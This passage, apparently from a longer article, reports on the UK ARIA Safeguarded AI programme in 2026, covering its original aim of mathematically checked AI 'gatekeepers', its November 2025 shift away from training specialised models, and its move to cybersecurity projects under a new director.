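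### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could control physical systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", systems that check its actions against a specification.

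In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to train specialised AI models. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity.

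Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains a technical advisor. Ammann published the new plan in May 2026. According to the plan, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in total, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices.

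ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and does not suggest that modelling the physical world proved impossible. The changes are therefore not evidence for the objection, but they postpone its test. The first-round projects on physical applications will run to their planned end. Researchers on one of them have interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and have built mathematical models of how those chains operate. Energy, transport and medical devices remain later targets in the new plan. The programme ends in late 2027, and one of Ammann's open questions is how quickly the methods can spread from cybersecurity to other fields.
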